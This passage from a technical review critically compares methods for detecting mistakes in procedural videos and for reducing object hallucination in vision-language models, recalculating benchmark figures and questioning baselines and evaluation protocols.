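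| GTG2Vid | Yes | 79.7 | 33.0 |
| AEM | Yes | 66.7 | 39.0 |
| ZeProM, 35 billion parameters | No | 80.1 | 34.8 |
| ZeProM, 397 billion parameters | No | 84.1 | 41.0 |

The larger version of ZeProM beat every trained system on both averages, though GTG2Vid did better on the oatmeal recipe. On CaptainCook4D, the trained systems kept a small lead. The best of them had an EDA of 72.3, against 69.6 for the smaller version of ZeProM and 69.0 for the larger. The larger version's F1 of 17.9 cannot be compared with the scores of Video-LLaVA and TimeChat, because ZeProM also had to find where each step began and ended.

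ZeProM was weaker at finding omitted steps. It was correct in 72.1% of cases, three points below GTG2Vid. On a stricter measure of how well the predicted omissions matched the real ones, it scored 43.5, below both trained systems that can detect omissions (48.4 and 54.2). For the coffee recipe, that score was only 10.5.

### How often ZeProM raises false alarms

Ozsoy and colleagues report neither a hallucination rate nor a false-alarm rate, and F1 is a poor guide to either. If the 41.0 were a single F1 score instead of an average over steps, anywhere from 26% to 100% of the reported mistakes could be real.

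Another of their experiments is more informative. They ran the model several times with sampling and scored each segment by how often it was marked as an error. They then calculated the AUC, including for the original run, which gives only yes/no labels. With such labels, the AUC is the average of two shares: the mistakes that the system flags and the correct material that it leaves alone. It follows that

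share of mistakes flagged − share of correct material flagged = 2 × AUC − 1

The last column applies this formula to the original run. (The caption names the smaller model, but the EDA scores match those of the larger one.)

| Recipe | EDA | AUC, original run | AUC, ten runs | Lead of mistakes over correct material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quesadilla | 85.2 | 0.677 | 0.721 | 35 points |
| Oatmeal | 83.1 | 0.537 | 0.583 | 7 points |
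| Pinwheels | 80.2 | 0.624 | 0.772 | 25 points |
| Coffee | 89.3 | 0.570 | 0.553 | 14 points |
| Tea | 82.7 | 0.634 | 0.718 | 27 points |
| Average | 84.1 | 0.608 | 0.669 | 22 points |

If ZeProM flagged 10% of the correct material, it would catch only about 32% of the mistakes. Coffee has the highest EDA but an AUC close to chance. This could happen if most of the material is correct and the system rarely flags anything, because it would then be right most of the time. A program that never reports a mistake would have an AUC of 0.5, and its EDA would be a useful baseline. Repeated runs raised the average AUC but required correspondingly more computation for each video.

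ZeProM mistook raisins for coffee and a knife for a spoon in one EgoPER video. Ozsoy and colleagues attribute these errors to the model, but others to the labels. In the same video, the cook poured water into a cup and then into the bowl. The annotators marked this as a mistake, while ZeProM classified it as one correct action. Whether such corrections count as mistakes is debatable, and ZeProM's F1 on them was 31.8. But its F1 on the other types of error was only 43 to 48, so unclear corrections explain only part of the low score.

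A "zero-shot" method can also be adapted to its benchmark. The printed prompt names the ingredients and tools of the quesadilla recipe and gives examples of errors, such as placing the tortilla on the table instead of the cutting board. Ozsoy and colleagues do not say which videos they used while writing it. ZeProM also achieved its highest F1 on the quesadilla recipe. A test on an unfamiliar procedure, with the general part of the prompt fixed in advance, would show how well the method transfers.

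### A perfect score without watching the video

ZeProM processes the whole video before answering. An assistant that warns people while they work can use only past frames, and tests of such "online" systems have had a serious flaw. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation of two of these systems, PREGO and DTGL. The evaluators end each test video at the person's first mistake. The system divides the shortened video into segments, and the evaluators count the last one as its report of a mistake.

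Every video therefore ends with a mistake, so a program can score well without looking at a frame. It reports two events at fixed times, the first as correct and the second as a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that this rule scored an F1 of 1.00 on both benchmarks, one of toy assembly and one of tent pitching. DTGL scored 0.54 and 0.47, and PREGO 0.33 and 0.29. A less artificial control, which used only the length and number of steps in correct recordings, scored 0.50 and 0.52. The published results therefore provide no evidence that either system recognises mistakes from the video.

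Cutting the video also removes everything that happens after the first mistake. In the full annotations of the toy-assembly collection, 73% of the mistakes follow an earlier one.

The flaw does not affect ZeProM, which has to locate mistakes within complete videos. However, on CaptainCook4D, Ozsoy and colleagues followed common practice and tested only recordings that contain mistakes, so those results do not measure how often ZeProM would report a mistake when the person made none.

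Wen and colleagues propose a test that measures this. It uses complete recordings, including correct ones, and sets each system's alarm threshold on separate videos to allow a certain number of false alarms per minute of correct work. They also ran three controls that received no images and based their alarms on the elapsed time, the number of steps so far, or how often people had made a mistake at that point in the training data.

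Wen and colleagues' own system, PROVIA, is not training-free, because it trains several small networks on features from a frozen image encoder. It keeps separate records of what the person did and how far the task has correctly advanced. The table shows the percentage of mistakes detected when the threshold allowed 0.1 or 1 false alarm per minute. The second and third rows each give the best result among systems of that kind.

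| | CaptainCook4D: 0.1 / 1 | IndustReal: 0.1 / 1 | HoloAssist: 0.1 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVIA | 15.4 / 83.9 | 9.8 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 21.0 |
| Best other video system | 12.8 / 84.5 | 25.5 / 88.2 | 1.5 / 9.9 |
| Best control without images | 10.2 / 82.6 | 29.4 / 88.2 | 1.8 / 13.9 |

With one false alarm allowed per minute, a control that received no video found 83% of the mistakes on CaptainCook4D, almost as many as the video systems. Frequent alarms catch most mistakes there because nearly a third of the steps contain a mistake. With one false alarm allowed per ten minutes, PROVIA did best but missed 85% of the mistakes. On IndustReal, a collection of toy-assembly videos, no video system beat all three controls at any false-alarm limit. That test contains only 17 mistakes, so its percentages are unreliable.

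None of these systems is a large VLM, and ZeProM might do better. Its output could be tested the same way if someone scored the segments by repeated sampling and allowed alarms only after each segment ended. ZeProM would also need to process the video as it unfolds, because with the whole recording it can use later events to judge earlier ones.

### Staged checks on construction sites

Another approach makes a frozen model clear several checks before it reports anything. Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, built such a pipeline for photographs of building sites. It looks for ten types of hazard, including falls, collapses and electrocution. Some involve a person's mistake, such as working without protective equipment, and others an unsafe condition that someone has left in place. The pipeline has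 four stages:

1. An image encoder finds the five most similar photographs in a collection of 1,040 and retrieves the hazards that people marked in them.
2. GPT-4V examines the new photograph with these examples. It confirms a hazard only if it sees at least one sign from each of three groups: unsafe behaviour, unsafe physical conditions and failures of organisation or safety controls.
3. For each confirmed hazard, the system retrieves three safety regulations.
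4. A language model writes the report.

For a fall, the three signs might be a worker near an open edge, a missing guardrail and a missing safety barrier. The last two can be the same visible fact, so the rule may require less evidence than it appears to.

The researchers tested nine versions on 260 other photographs with 421 marked hazards. They counted a false claim as a hallucination only if the photograph showed none of the signs required for that type of hazard. If a sign was visible but the situation was safe, or the image was too poor to tell, they counted the claim as another kind of false alarm. In the table, "false claims" is 1 minus the published precision, and both error rates are shares of all reported hazards.

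| Version | False claims | Hallucinated claims | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with a general question | 54.9% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Structured prompt | 38.8% | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| Structured prompt, majority of five answers | 32.6% | 27.8% | 72.4% |
| General question, then a second look at each claim | 24.2% | 18.5% | 70.6% |
| Regulations retrieved first | 27.9% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Similar photographs | 5.0% | 4.3% | 89.8% |
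| Condition checks | 9.8% | 8.1% | 86.1% |
| Similar photographs and condition checks | 1.3% | 1.0% | 89.9% |
| Full pipeline with regulations and report | 6.1% | 6.1% | 89.6% |

F1 rises from 0.535 in the first row to 0.917 in the last, but the first row is a weak baseline. Its prompt is only a question about what hazards are present, which encourages a long list. Hallucination falls by 49 percentage points overall, and the structured prompt alone accounts for 21 of them. Adding similar photographs lowers the rate to 4.3%, and the condition checks then lower it to 1.0%.

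The report stage undoes some of this, raising the number of false claims from about 5 of 384 to about 25 of 402. Orooje and colleagues explain that the language model sometimes added unsupported hazards after reading the regulations, despite instructions not to. Woodpecker also leaves the final wording to a language model. A program that copied the confirmed hazards into a fixed template would avoid such additions.

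The gain was similar with other VLMs. The rate fell from 44.9% to 4.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62.3% to 11.2% with LLaVA-1.6. The full pipeline took 3.6 seconds per photograph, compared with 2.1 seconds for GPT-4V alone.

It is less clear why similar photographs help so much. They may show the model what a hazard looks like, but their labels also show which hazards are common in such scenes and what annotators tend to mark. The test photographs come from the same three public sources as the collection, although the researchers kept scenes and projects apart and removed near-duplicates. The model does more than copy labels, because with only one retrieved photograph the full pipeline found 84% of the hazards, while the retrieved labels covered 69%. Orooje and colleagues also attribute a third of the remaining false claims to the retrieved labels when the system retrieved five photographs,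 and half when it retrieved twenty. Giving the model five unrelated photographs with their labels would help separate these effects, as would copying the most common retrieved labels without using a VLM.

Some published results conflict with the description of the method. The second look in the fourth row could only remove claims from the first row's answers, which contained 65.8% of the hazards, yet it found 70.6%. Either the verifier added hazards against its instructions or it started from different answers. In a printed example, the pipeline reports a fall hazard from a scaffold while noting that it observed no unsafe behaviour, although its own rule should have blocked that report.

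### Fewer hallucinations or fewer false alarms

Unusually, the construction study counts hallucinations separately from other false alarms, but its two headline rates may not keep them separate. In the first and last rows of the table, hallucinations account for all the false claims. That is surprising for the general question, since Orooje and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a fall hazard on a properly guarded scaffold, which by their definition could be a false alarm without being a hallucination.

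Their results by image quality also disagree with the final figure:

| Photographs | False claims | Hallucinated claims | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 3.9% | 3.0% | 93.5% |
| Dark | 7.2% | 5.2% | 84.6% |
| Blurred | 9.3% | 6.8% | 77.2% |
| Partly hidden hazard | 8.1% | 5.9% | 80.6% |

In every group, about a quarter of the false claims were not hallucinations. If the number of claims per photograph was similar across groups, the overall hallucination rate would be between 4% and 5%. The published 6.1% matches the rate of false claims instead. The fall from 55% to 6% is therefore a better measure of the drop in false claims than of the drop in hallucination, though hallucination clearly fell too. Poor images also made the pipeline miss more hazards, and a user could wrongly take a lack of warnings as a sign that the site was safe.

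The full pipeline's low share of false claims depends on how common hazards are. The test photographs average 1.6 hazards each, and the pipeline made about one false claim per eleven photographs. Suppose only one in ten photographs from a real site showed hazards, again averaging 1.6 each, and the rate of false claims per photograph stayed the same. Out of 100 photographs, the pipeline would report about 15 real hazards and 9 false ones, so nearly 40% of its warnings would be wrong.

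## How much of the gain survives harder tests

A method that reduces errors on easy questions may not reduce them on hard ones. Researchers make tests harder by asking about absent objects that would fit the scene, by collecting or editing images that models tend to get wrong, and by degrading images or altering them to cause mistakes. POPE provides the most detailed results, because its three splits differ only in how plausible the absent objects are.

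### Gains on POPE's three splits

Guo and colleagues tested five methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, using 3,000 questions per split from each of COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. The methods include DAMO, which smooths the changes in the hidden states from layer to layer, and VISTA, which steers the hidden states with a vector computed from contrasting images. The first five rows of the table give the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets. The last two rows come from other studies of the same model and cover only COCO. The ratio is the gain on the adversarial split divided by the gain on the random split, and is given only where the random gain is clearly above zero.

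| Method | Baseline | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD (contrastive decoding) | Greedy | −0.8 | −4.6 | −6.8 | – |
| PAI (attention) | Greedy | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | – |
| DAMO (layers) | Greedy | −2.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 | – |
| FADE (layers) | Greedy | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| VISTA (steering) | Greedy | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| CRoPS (contrastive decoding) | Nucleus sampling | +2.1 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 1.5 |
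| VAP (altered image) | Original image | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.2 | 1.1 |

No method improved on greedy decoding by more than 0.2 points on the adversarial questions. FADE and VISTA gained half a point on the random split but lost about half a point or more on the adversarial one. Over all 27,000 questions, accuracy stayed at 86.1% with FADE. Guo and colleagues emphasise that FADE raised average F1 from 86.0 to 86.3, but at the same accuracy, F1 is higher when a model says "yes" more often, and FADE slightly increased the share of "yes" answers.

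Even the F1 gain may be overstated, because Guo and colleagues chose FADE's layer and strength using results on POPE itself. With the strength fixed at 0.5, five of the nine layers they tried gave a lower average F1 than greedy decoding.

Guo and colleagues give no margins of error, but a rough one is easy to calculate. On a yes/no question, every changed answer either corrects an error or introduces one. If a method changes a share *d* of *n* answers, and about half of the changes go each way, the 95% margin for the change in accuracy is about

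1.96 × √(d / n)

For a method that changes 5% of 9,000 answers, the margin of error is 0.5 points. The small gains and losses in the table could therefore be due to chance, but VCD's losses on the harder splits are too large to be. Questions about the same photograph are not independent, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

Whether VCD appears to help depends on the baseline. In Anand and colleagues' tests on COCO, VCD gained 0.8 points over nucleus sampling on the random split, 1.0 on the popular split and 1.3 on the adversarial split. In Guo's tests, also on COCO, it gained 1.4 points over greedy decoding on the random split but lost 0.6 on the popular split and 3.9 on the adversarial split. The baseline also matters for CRoPS, which reached 79.6% on the adversarial questions, compared with 85.1% for greedy decoding in Guo's tests.

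### Why a gain can grow on harder questions

A larger gain on adversarial questions does not prove that a method makes better use of the image. Let *r* be the share of present objects that the model confirms and *f* the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Half of the questions concern each kind, so

change in accuracy = (change in r − change in f) / 2

The change in *r* should be the same in every split, because every split contains the same questions about present objects. Any difference between splits must come from *f*, which starts much higher on adversarial questions.

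Suppose a method only makes the model answer "no" more often. Recall falls by one point, and the false-positive rate *f* falls from 5% to 3% on the random split and from 30% to 24% on the adversarial split. The gain is then (−1 + 2) / 2 = 0.5 points on the random split and (−1 + 6) / 2 = 2.5 points on the adversarial split. The adversarial gain is five times as large because that split had more excess "yes" answers to correct, even though the method hasn't improved the model's recognition of what is in the image.

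On A-OKVQA, DAMO lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 2.0 points on the easier random split and raised it by 1.7 on the harder adversarial split. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the model confirmed about 88% of present objects with greedy decoding and 82% with DAMO. Its false "yes" answers fell from 6% to 4% of absent objects on the random split and from 27% to 19% on the adversarial split, where the drop outweighed the extra missed objects. SSAV, which adjusts answers with an object detector, also lost accuracy on random questions and gained it on adversarial ones.

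VCD makes the model answer "yes" more often. On COCO, it raised the share of present objects the model confirmed from 79% to about 90%. That gain outweighed the extra hallucinations on the random split (up from 2% to 11%) but not on the adversarial split (up from 9% to 27%).

CRoPS's ratio, by contrast, is 1.5 only because recall seems to have fallen slightly on the random split and risen slightly on the adversarial one. The present objects are the same in both splits, so this difference must come from rounding or from randomness in sampling. Without it, the ratio would be close to 1, because the published scores imply that hallucinations fell by about five points on both splits, from 16% to 11% on the random one and from 33% to 28% on the adversarial one.

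VAP adds optimised noise to the image, and Zhang and colleagues report gains on all three splits for eight models. The ratio ranges from 0.8 for InstructBLIP to 2.4 for InternVL2, but the InternVL2 figure is probably based on a misprint. The paper lists the model's adversarial accuracy before VAP as 82.0%, but its precision and recall imply 82.9%. With that correction, the gain would be 1.9 points instead of 2.8, and the ratio would be 1.6. VAP's gains averaged only about one point, but a shift towards "no" cannot explain them because VAP also raised recall.

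### Images that models get wrong

Some test sets use images chosen to be difficult. HallusionBench combines visual illusions with questions that encourage a model to answer from its expectations. DASH collects photographs in which models report an object that isn't there. Guo, Anand and Zhang and their colleagues do not list DASH among their benchmarks, so their results don't show whether their methods help on such photographs.

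Guo and colleagues report a score called "HalBench" for three models released in 2025. They never define it, but it may be HallusionBench. The table shows how adversarial POPE F1 and this score change relative to greedy decoding. DCLA combines information from several layers to keep them consistent.

| Method | InternVL3-8B: POPE / HalBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: POPE / HalBench | Qwen3-VL-8B: POPE / HalBench |
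|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | −0.3 / −0.3 | +0.5 / −0.2 | −0.1 / +1.0 |
| VCD | −0.4 / −2.8 | +0.9 / +0.3 | −0.6 / −1.5 |
| DCLA | −0.1 / −1.1 | +0.4 / −1.0 | 0.0 / −0.7 |
| DAMO | +0.4 / +1.6 | −0.2 / −0.7 | +0.4 / +1.5 |
| FADE | −0.3 / −2.0 | +0.1 / −0.7 | +0.2 / +0.4 |

No method raised the HalBench score on all three models, and DCLA lowered it on all three. Scores with greedy decoding were between 50 and 57, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Guo and colleagues don't report the number of questions or margins of error, so changes of one or two points may mean little.

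Zhang and colleagues also tested VAP on BEAF (short for "before-after"), a set of 26,064 questions. BEAF's developers removed objects from photographs, and the test pairs questions about the same object in the original and edited versions. A model should change its answer from "yes" to "no" when the object is gone, but one that relies on the surroundings may keep answering "yes", for example when a chair has been removed but the table is still there. The results table gives percentages of these question pairs.

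| Model | "Yes", then "no" (correct) | "Yes" both times |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.3 → 34.8 | 60.7 → 60.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 54.8 → 56.2 | 33.7 → 32.5 |
| InternVL2 | 64.1 → 66.2 | 12.6 → 11.6 |
| Ovis1.6-Gemma2 | 66.3 → 68.6 | 19.9 → 19.7 |

On BEAF, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" when asked about a removed object in 61% of the pairs, and VAP barely changed that rate. VAP had raised the same model's accuracy by 1.2 points on POPE's adversarial questions. Averaged over the eight models, VAP raised accuracy on BEAF by 0.4 points, about a third of its gain on POPE's adversarial questions. Editing an image can leave traces of the removed object, so some of the repeated "yes" answers may be more reasonable than they look. Even so, the differences between models are far larger than the effect of VAP. Switching from LLaVA-1.5 to InternVL2 cut the repeated "yes" answers by 48 points.

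### Corrupted and attacked images

Photographs from phones, vehicles and building-site cameras are often blurred, dark or noisy. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues report how their methods perform on such images. Orooje and colleagues' construction pipeline missed more hazards in blurred photographs, but GPT-4V alone may have done worse on them too, so this does not show whether the pipeline lost its advantage.

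Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of image damage when they varied the strength of the noise that VAP adds, which is usually 2. On InternVL2, accuracy rose and then fell as the strength increased, and at 16 or more it was lower than with the original image. But the photographs were clean before VAP added its noise, whereas a test of robustness would start with damaged photographs and compare the answers with and without VAP.

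An attack is harder to resist than accidental damage, because someone chooses the change to the image in order to cause a particular mistake. Xu and colleagues produced hallucinations in this way, but used the altered images to train a model. How training-free methods would cope can be partly predicted from the way they work:

- If an attack raised the probability of a wrong yes/no answer above about 91%, VCD's plausibility constraint would normally keep that answer.
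- PAI increases the weight of the visual tokens, including any that the attack has corrupted.
- A separate detector may help if the attack does not fool it too. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder comes from CLIP, so a checker that also uses CLIP could be vulnerable to the same change.

These predictions have not been tested. Testing them would require attacks on the original model alone and attacks on the model and its correction method together. A method that resists only the first kind could fail as soon as an attacker knew about it.

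### From older to newer models

VCD improved POPE scores for one size of LLaVA-1.5 but lowered them for another. In tests on COCO by Guo and colleagues, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 85.9 to 86.6 but lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's from 85.7 to 81.7. On the larger model, VISTA and DAMO also scored about 1.6 points below greedy decoding. PAI and FADE scored 0.4 points above it, although Guo and colleagues again searched for FADE's best layer and strength on the test questions.

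Reversals are larger in captioning. On LLaVA-1.5, VISTA cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8% to 19.2%, the lowest of any method Guo and colleagues tried, but recall fell from 81% to 63%. On mPLUG-Owl2, VISTA raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 57.8% to 69.8%.

On the models from 2025, VCD gave the most varied results. It raised the caption hallucination rate of InternVL3 from 29.2% to 31.4%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL from 36.6% to 32.4% and that of Qwen3-VL from 57.4% to 26.6%. Much of Qwen3-VL's improvement probably came from naming fewer objects, since the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%. If errors are independent, these rates correspond to about eight objects per caption with greedy decoding and four with VCD. Guo and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length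 for these models, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

CRoPS transferred more consistently, though it reduced hallucination in captions less on the newer models. Anand and colleagues found that it lowered the caption hallucination rate by 31% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 11% on LLaVA-NeXT (from 37.4% to 33.2%) and 19% on Qwen2-VL, with little change in recall. On POPE's adversarial questions, it gained 3.2, 2.2 and 1.5 points respectively. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 12 to 15 points on all three models. All these comparisons use sampling as the baseline.

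Results on a new model also depend on who adapts the method to it. With VAF, which strengthens the image's contribution in some layers, Qwen2-VL scored 86.9 on adversarial questions when Ji and colleagues tested it. Anand and colleagues, who call the method ClearSight, found that it lowered Qwen2-VL's average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 73.5%. It also cut caption hallucinations from 33.2% to 13.5%, but recall fell from 68% to 38%. Such a large gap between the two teams' results probably reflects different implementations, so a poor score for a rival method is weak evidence that the method itself fails on a new model.

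### Attributes, counting and position

MME's separate scores for existence, number, position and colour show whether a method helps with more than absent objects. Yin and colleagues reported gains in all four categories for DMAS, the method that picks a steering vector for each question. The table sets their results for LLaVA-1.5 beside those of Guo and colleagues:

| Category | Yin: original model | Yin: DMAS | Guo: greedy | Guo: FADE |
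|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 175.7 | 195.0 | 190.0 | 190.0 |
| Number | 124.7 | 158.3 | 155.0 | 160.0 |
| Position | 114.0 | 133.3 | 128.3 | 133.3 |
| Colour | 151.0 | 173.3 | 170.0 | 170.0 |
| Total | 565.3 | 660.0 | 643.3 | 653.3 |

DMAS appears to gain 95 points in total over its own baseline, but it scores only 17 points higher than Guo's greedy baseline. The two baselines are 78 points apart, probably because they used different decoding, prompts or software.

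MME's counting and position categories have only 60 questions each, two per image. The benchmark adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct, so one more correct answer can add 1.7 + 3.3 = 5 points. Guo and colleagues call FADE's five-point gain in counting "particularly notable", but that gain and the one in position may each amount to one more correct answer.

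On Qwen-VL, DMAS raised the colour score from 173.0 to 185.0 but the position score only from 131.7 to 133.3. ICT, an earlier steering method that Yin and colleagues included in their comparison, raised the existence score by 25 points but lowered the position score to 108.3. A method can therefore make a model better at recognising objects but worse at locating them.

MMHal-Bench includes questions that assume an absent object is present, and no method improved on greedy decoding on these questions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.33 with greedy decoding and with DAMO, 1.25 with FADE, 0.83 with VCD and 0.75 with PAI. These differences are unreliable because there are only about 12 such questions. With FADE, the score for spatial relations rose from 1.92 to 2.08, a total of two rating points across a dozen answers.

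### General ability

The settings that reduce hallucination can harm other abilities. For POPE, Guo and colleagues applied FADE to layer 18 of LLaVA-1.5 at a strength of 0.6. On MME, a strength of 0.5 at that layer lowered the score for the ten perception tasks from 1,506 to 1,431. The MME score for reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code was 291, compared with 363 at a strength of 0.01. The gain they report on MME, from 1,506 to 1,519, comes from a different layer and a strength of 0.02, which leaves the model almost unchanged. Someone who uses one model for many kinds of questions cannot choose a new setting for each benchmark.

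Anand and colleagues tested general ability with MathVista, a set of math problems with images. Compared with ordinary sampling, CRoPS raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 27.4 to 28.9 and LLaVA-NeXT's from 34.8 to 38.0. On Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the three models, it lowered the score from 56.9 to 55.6, and the six other methods they tested lowered it further, to between 52.0 and 55.1. They describe CRoPS as performing at or near the top across models, although ordinary sampling scored highest on Qwen2-VL. The loss does not extend to every ability, since CRoPS raised Qwen2-VL's score on MME from 2,058 to 2,184.

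### Comparisons under one protocol

Many of the conflicts between studies come from differences in prompts, caption lengths and baselines, which a comparison under one protocol would remove. The controlled tests by Yin, Si and Wang and by Bendre and colleagues come closest to an independent comparison, but they cover only a few contrastive methods. Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues made a broader but not independent comparison in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), testing their own method, TTH, against greedy decoding, beam search and several earlier methods on three older models.

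TTH uses CLIP to check words as the model chooses them. At each step it takes the ten most probable tokens and uses WordNet, a dictionary database, to find those that name objects. If there are at least two, CLIP measures how well the image matches "a photo of" each one. TTH stretches these scores to the same range as the tokens' logits and combines the two:

new logit = H × CLIP score + (1 − H) × original logit

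*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the object words, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all the words are equally likely. CLIP therefore has more influence when the model is less certain.

In the earlier example of the table and lamp, the logits are 2 for "chair", 1 for "lamp" and −1 for "cat", which give an *H* of 0.65. If CLIP's similarities for these words are 0.22, 0.28 and 0.18, rescaling them to the range from −1 to 2 gives 0.2, 2 and −1. The final score weights the rescaled similarity by 0.65 and the logit by 0.35. "Chair" gets 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.83 and "lamp" gets 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65, so the model writes "lamp".

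The stretching discards information about how far apart CLIP's scores for the words are. With two candidates, the word CLIP scores higher always receives the higher logit, however small its lead. That word then ranks first whenever *H* exceeds 0.5, which happens if the model gives its own top word less than about 89% of the probability the two share. CLIP also cannot reject every candidate, so one word still receives the top score even if neither object is in the picture.

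For captions, Tamjidi and colleagues used three samples of 500 COCO images. They also used OPOPE, which applies POPE's lists of present and absent objects to captions by checking which objects a caption mentions. They label one of their OPOPE measures F1, but it matches a formula that gives precision far more weight than recall. It is more informative to calculate the two kinds of mention separately from the published accuracy and precision. The results for LLaVA-1.5, averaged over the three splits, were:

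| Method | Captions with an absent object | Present objects mentioned | Absent objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20.4% | 64% | 5.6% |
| Beam search | 19.5% | 64% | 5.2% |
| VCD | 20.3% | 62% | 5.9% |
| OPERA | 17.5% | 64% | 5.4% |
| HALC | 16.9% | 60% | 4.4% |
| Nullu | 15.2% | 63% | 4.4% |
| TTH | 14.3% | 65% | 4.4% |

HALC, an earlier decoding method, reduced hallucination partly by mentioning fewer objects. TTH mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image than greedy decoding did, and fewer objects that weren't there, as a useful correction should. Because TTH used beam search with three beams, the fair baseline is 19.5%, and most of its gain remains against that baseline.

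TTH's lead over Nullu is less certain. With 1,500 captions, TTH's hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, twice the gap between the two methods. On mPLUG-Owl2 the gap was only 0.4 points. Tamjidi and colleagues apparently reused earlier results for greedy decoding, beam search and Nullu. Their figures are identical to those that Cheraghian and colleagues published, and two researchers worked on both papers. The comparison does not include MPD, the weight edit by Zhu and colleagues, which has the same greedy baseline. MPD had lower hallucination rates than TTH on all three models (12.8% on LLaVA-1.5).

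Tamjidi and colleagues acknowledge that TTH is of limited use for yes/no questions and does not correct attributes such as colour or size. They report that it processed 0.59 images per second, compared with 0.72 for greedy decoding, 0.09 for OPERA and 0.02 for HALC. But they measured TTH's speed with greedy decoding and its caption quality on LLaVA-1.5 with three beams, so a user would not get the reported speed and quality together.
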